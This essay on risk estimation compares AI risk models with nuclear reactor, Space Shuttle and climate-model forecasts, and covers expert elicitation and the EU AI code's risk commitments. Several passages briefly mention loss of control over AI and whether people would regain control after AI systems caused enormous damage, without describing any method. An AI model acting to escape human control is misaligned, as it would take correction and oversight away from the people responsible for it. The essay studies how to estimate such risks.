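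None of these misuse studies uses Cooke's method. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts who were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges. The correlation varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts, but it is not evidence of who was right, since the whole group might be wrong. Parry and colleagues came closer to Cooke's method by scoring their forecasters on 12 questions with known answers and looking separately at the best fifth, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. This group's median estimate of the risk of a major outbreak was 0.18% before the trial results and 0.10% afterwards, compared with 0.3% and 0.2% for all forecasters.

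The method depends on finding test questions that resemble the real one. A security expert could estimate how many companies reported ransomware attacks last year, but a good answer would show only that the expert knows about crime, which is different from knowing how AI will change it. The results of unpublished AI trials make better test questions, and researchers could collect experts' predictions before each new trial. This would also give virologists and superforecasters a track record in the kind of judgement that misuse models require.

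### What the EU asks companies to estimate

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, made risk modelling a formal commitment for AI companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced AI.

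Companies that sign the code commit to model how each systemic risk could lead to harm, use what they learn to design their tests, and estimate the risk's likelihood and severity. The four risks it names are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The code lets a company express its estimate in words, such as "moderate", instead of as a number. Aviation rules are much stricter. The US regulator requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, as Murray and colleagues note in their paper on methods.

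SaferAI designed its method to work for all four of the code's risks but has tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. Loss of control would be the hardest to model this way, because it has no record of past losses to provide a baseline. A verbal rating avoids false precision there, but if two companies both report a "moderate" risk, a regulator can't tell whether they mean the same probability.

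## What happened when models and experts disagreed in other fields

Nuclear engineers, NASA and climate scientists have all had to judge surprising estimates before events could confirm them. In three well-documented cases, later evidence helps show which parts of each side's reasoning were sound.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In the early 1970s the US Atomic Energy Commission wanted to convince the public that reactor accidents were very unlikely. No commercial American reactor of the usual water-cooled type had ever melted its core, so the commission could not estimate the risk from past meltdowns. It asked Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to direct a calculation instead. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), published the result in 1975. The *Reactor Safety Study*, also called WASH-1400, put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per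 reactor per year, with a stated uncertainty of a factor of five either way (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000).

Rasmussen's team used fault trees and event trees. An event tree starts from a fault such as a burst pipe and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. The team had data on how often pumps and valves failed, but none on whole meltdowns. American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year) without a meltdown. That record was 99% likely if the study's figure was right and 82% likely if the true risk was 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, so it was a poor test of the estimate.

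The executive summary, by far the most widely read part, compared reactors with other dangers. It estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that an accident at any of 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people, the same as for a meteor. Critics thought this estimate was far too reassuring. According to WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, Henry Kendall of the Union of Concerned Scientists argued in 1977 that the study had probably underestimated the likelihood and consequences of accidents.

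After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a panel of seven, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, that included past critics and past defenders of the study. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain its error range was too narrow.

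Lewis and colleagues found mistakes in both directions. The study made the risk look too high by not accounting for operators improvising in an emergency, as they had during a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. But it may also have missed some kinds of accident, and it dealt poorly with common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safety systems at once, so the risk looked too low. Lewis and colleagues also doubted that fires and earthquakes contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed, and found that some of its statistical methods were wrong.

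They still considered fault trees and event trees sound, and wanted the NRC to use them more, especially for comparing one accident sequence with another. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that the risk was well below the limit set by operating experience. By 1978 the largest American reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a meltdown. That record alone rules out, with 95% confidence, only a risk above about 1 in 100 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was 200 times lower than that limit, and the difference came from the model.

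Industry reviewers disagreed with the panel's neutrality on whether the study's total risk estimate was too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, which defends earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, argues that the study's risk figures were at most four times too low and most likely about 12 times too high, but it accepts that the error range was much too narrow.

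In January 1979 the NRC accepted the panel's findings. In a statement to Congress, its chairman withdrew the commission's endorsement of the executive summary and said that the NRC no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC did not adopt another estimate, but it let its staff keep using the method to compare designs and accident sequences, and it supported wider use where the data were good enough.

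### Three Mile Island

About two months later, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. When engineers could look inside the reactor years later, they found that about half the core had melted.

In *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short NRC history, the commission's historian Thomas Wellock points out that Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant and operator error as important contributors to the risk. Six months before the Three Mile Island accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation paid too little attention to these findings. The team's study had already proved useful in another case, by tracing much of the core-melt risk at one type of reactor to a check valve problem, which the affected plants had dealt with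 by 1978.

The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* says the Three Mile Island accident restored the study's credibility. That is fair for the study's method, but too generous to its central estimate of core-melt risk. If the risk was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, as the study estimated, the chance of a core melt in about 300 reactor-years was only 1.5%. At the top of the study's range, 1 in 4,000, it was about 7%. One accident can't establish a rate, but this one made the central estimate look too low.

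### Counting near-accidents

Lewis and colleagues had also recommended that the NRC analyse near-accidents as they occurred. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, did this for 1969 to 1979. They searched about 19,400 reports from nuclear plants and selected 169 precursors, events that could form part of a path to severe core damage. For each one they estimated the chance that it would have ended in such damage, given what had already gone wrong. If those chances are c₁ to cₙ, a simple estimate of the accident rate is

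(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / number of reactor-years

In an invented example, 400 reactor-years include one accident, which counts as 1, and three near-accidents, which had 40%, 15% and 5% chances of becoming accidents. The total is 1.6, which gives a rate of one accident per 250 reactor-years. Without the accident, the rate would be about one per 670 reactor-years, so near-accidents help estimate the rate even when no accident has happened yet.

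Minarick and Kukielka's estimate was between about 1 in 590 and 1 in 220 per reactor-year, or 34 to 90 times the 1975 figure. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of it. The Browns Ferry fire was another large contributor, which supports the panel's doubts about how the study had treated fires.

The comparison is not quite fair, because severe core damage includes accidents that stop short of a melt. The near-accident method also depends on judgement. Basin, Erdmann and colleagues worked for the company that had done much of the analysis. Their *Independent Review of NUREG/CR-2497* (1983) says the analysts gave operators a 90% chance of making an easy repair from the control room and a 50% chance of making one at the equipment itself. If operators manage the easy repair 99% of the time, the chance of failure is a tenth as large, and so is that part of the estimate. Basin and colleagues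 advised readers to treat the result as a rough indicator of past performance. According to a preface to Minarick and Kukielka's own report, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or 10 to 100 times too high. If it was 100 times too high, Rasmussen's figure was about right.

*Board Notification* (Purple, 1982), an NRC memo to the boards that license reactors, said reactor modifications since the accidents should remove about 85% of the risk. The remaining risk would still be 5 to 14 times the 1975 figure. The United States has since run around a hundred reactors for more than four decades without another core melt, so its record, including Three Mile Island, is one melt in something over 4,000 reactor-years. That rate is close to the pessimistic end of the study's range, but it doesn't show that the range was right, because operators improved the reactors partly in response to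 the accident.

The study's inputs were more accurate than its total. Many of its failure rates for individual systems were within a factor of ten of the rates Minarick and Kukielka calculated from plant reports. That can be accurate enough to show which weaknesses matter most, but errors multiply across a sequence of failures. If a meltdown requires three failures and each rate is three times too low, the estimate for the meltdown is 27 times too low.

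The NRC still counts near-accidents. Plants filed 165 event reports in 2024, of which 24 needed detailed analysis (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*).

### The Space Shuttle

In January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart soon after launch, killing all seven people on board. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report, that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He noted that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

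The engineers' figures fitted the history of rockets. A safety officer whom Feynman interviewed had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that NASA might get the failure rate below 1 in 100 by choosing and inspecting parts very carefully, but probably not as low as 1 in 1,000. NASA officials argued that the shuttle was different because it carried people, so its chance of success had to be very close to 100%, but the need to protect the crew isn't evidence that the shuttle was safe.

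Before the Challenger accident, two outside analysts, Robert Weatherwax and William Colglazier, used the record of earlier solid-fuel rockets to estimate the chance of a booster failure at roughly 1 in 35 per launch, in a 1983 review for the US Air Force. NASA's managers preferred their own engineering judgement. The working engineers were on the same side as the formal estimate, so this dispute doesn't fit the usual picture of a model against experts.

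*Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The table shows how well each figure fits that record.

| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights | Chance of a loss within 25 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | 0.025% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 22% |
| 1 in 35 | 50% | 52% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 93% |

NASA managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight, while engineers put it at about 1 in 100. The 24 safe flights before the Challenger disaster favoured the managers' figure by only about 1.3 to 1. Losing a shuttle within 25 flights was much stronger evidence, since it was almost 900 times as likely on the engineers' figure. Someone who had been 99% sure of the managers' figure, with 1 in 100 as the only alternative, should have been only about 10% sure of it afterwards.

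NASA also had near-accidents to learn from. On several flights before *Challenger*'s last, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the booster joints. The failure of one of these rings destroyed *Challenger*. On one earlier flight the gas had burned a third of the way through a ring, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman replied that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all. Similarly, a crack a third of the way through a bridge's beam would not show that the bridge was three times as strong as it needed to be. Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report* recounts that he thought officials had "fooled themselves" about the erosion and that management exaggerated the shuttle's reliability "to the point of fantasy".

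Counting cases of O-ring erosion the way Minarick and Kukielka had counted reactor faults would have given a much higher risk than 1 in 100,000. If ten of the 24 flights had shown erosion, and each case had a 2% chance of destroying the shuttle, the implied risk from the O-rings alone would have been 1 in 120 per flight. Both inputs are invented, but it is hard to choose plausible ones that give a risk as low as 1 in 100,000.

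Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts used what they had learned since the early flights to re-estimate their risk. They put it at roughly 1 in 10 per flight, falling to about 1 in 90 for the last flights. On these figures, the engineers had been far closer than the managers but still much too optimistic about the early flights, and NASA had been lucky to complete 24 of them. The reconstruction is itself a model, made with hindsight, so it is weaker evidence than the record of two shuttles lost in 135 flights, or 1 in 68.

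### Climate models that warmed too fast

In climate science, the surprising model results were too high. Equilibrium climate sensitivity is how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Research centres around the world periodically run the same simulations on their own models to compare the results. The models' sensitivities ranged from 2.1 to 4.7°C in the fifth of these comparison projects and from 1.8 to 5.6°C in the sixth, CMIP6. Several CMIP6 models were above 4.5°C, the top of the range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, had considered likely in 2013.

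Scientists had reason to take the hot models seriously. Mark Zelinka and colleagues traced much of the extra warming to clouds outside the tropics, which reflected less sunlight as the simulated world warmed. Modellers had good grounds for changing how they represented these clouds, and researchers at the UK Met Office found that the changes in their own hot model improved its short-range weather forecasts.

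Other tests also suggested that the hot models were too sensitive to carbon dioxide. In 2020 Katarzyna Tokarska and colleagues compared simulated and observed warming since about 1980. Before then, pollution particles had cooled the Earth by an uncertain amount, so a model that is too sensitive to carbon dioxide can match the earlier record if it also exaggerates that cooling. The worldwide effect of the particles changed less after 1980, so the two errors are less likely to cancel out. Several of the most sensitive models simulated faster warming than was observed. Jiang Zhu and colleagues ran one hot model on the Eocene, a warm period about 50 million years ago, and got tropical temperatures far above any estimate from fossils.

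A separate calculation supported a lower estimate than the hot models gave. Steven Sherwood and colleagues had combined evidence about clouds, recent warming and ancient climates, and found that climate sensitivity was probably between 2.6 and 3.9°C. In its 2021 report the IPCC settled on a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

The IPCC then had to decide how much the hot models should influence its projections. A simple average gives every model one vote. The alternative is to give more weight to models that match past warming. For example, suppose the Earth warmed by 0.6°C over some period, with an uncertainty of 0.15°C, and three models had simulated 0.6, 0.7 and 1.0°C. A common choice is to make each weight proportional to

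exp(−(simulated − observed)² / (2 × uncertainty²))

| Simulated past warming | Relative weight | Projected future warming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6°C | 1 | 3.0°C |
| 0.7°C | 0.80 | 3.5°C |
| 1.0°C | 0.03 | 5.5°C |

The simple average of the projections is 4.0°C and the weighted average is about 3.3°C. The IPCC used a more elaborate procedure, which took published projections that researchers had adjusted to fit past warming and combined them with results from a simpler climate model set to match the IPCC's own assessment of climate sensitivity.

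The IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report kept the "hot" climate models, which projected more warming than other evidence supported, and used them to explore outcomes that were unlikely but would be very harmful. It also described many effects of climate change by the amount of warming instead of by date. A model that reaches 2°C too early can still give useful information about rainfall in a world that is 2°C warmer.

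Nobody has observed the final outcome, and the test against recent warming isn't conclusive because natural variations in the Pacific Ocean may have held warming down for part of the period. That would make some hot models look worse than they are. This uncertainty is a good reason to give them a low weight instead of none.

### What settled the disputes, and what exists for AI

These three cases don't show how often models are right when they disagree with experts. The cases are famous partly because somebody made a serious mistake, and uneventful disagreements rarely attract investigations. Even a random sample of three would be too small. If models had been right in two of the three, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 99%. It is also unclear how to score the cases, since parts of the reactor model were sound but its overall risk estimate was poor, and formal estimates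 of the shuttle's risk agreed with the engineers.

Climate scientists evaluated the hot models mainly with independent data. They could test the models against measurements of past climates without waiting to see future warming. Similar data exist for some of the early steps in the AI risk models, such as how quickly AI systems improve and how much they help beginners in a laboratory. Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about the later steps, such as whether people would regain control after AI systems had caused enormous damage, and no such data exist for those.

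Near-accidents mattered for both reactors and the shuttle, and AI now has events that might count, such as the Hugging Face incident. But to put such an event into the NRC's formula, someone has to estimate the chance that it would have ended in catastrophe. A reactor analyst can list the pumps and valves that were still working and look up how often they fail. Nobody has a comparable list for AI, so one person might choose 1 in 1,000 and another 1 in 10 million, and their risk estimates would differ by a factor of 10,000. Analysts can still compare incidents by asking which safeguards failed and whether the same ones keep failing. They can also avoid NASA's mistake of treating an unexpected failure as reassuring because nobody was hurt.

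AI risk models contain many identifiable errors, and people have already found some in the *AI 2027* timelines model, Froolow's essay and the models of cyberattacks. But finding errors may not show which way a model is wrong. The Lewis panel found enough errors to show that the reactor study was overconfident, but not enough to tell whether its total was too high or too low. Correcting the timelines model moved its forecast later, but AI progress then went faster than the corrected version had predicted.

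Lewis and colleagues also thought peer review was the best way to make such a complicated study credible, and complained that WASH-1400 was so hard to follow that few outsiders could check it. Still, they could read all of it and question the people who wrote it. Some of the best evidence about AI is inside the companies that build it, and Anthropic redacted the most important evidence behind METR's estimate that the company's research had sped up.
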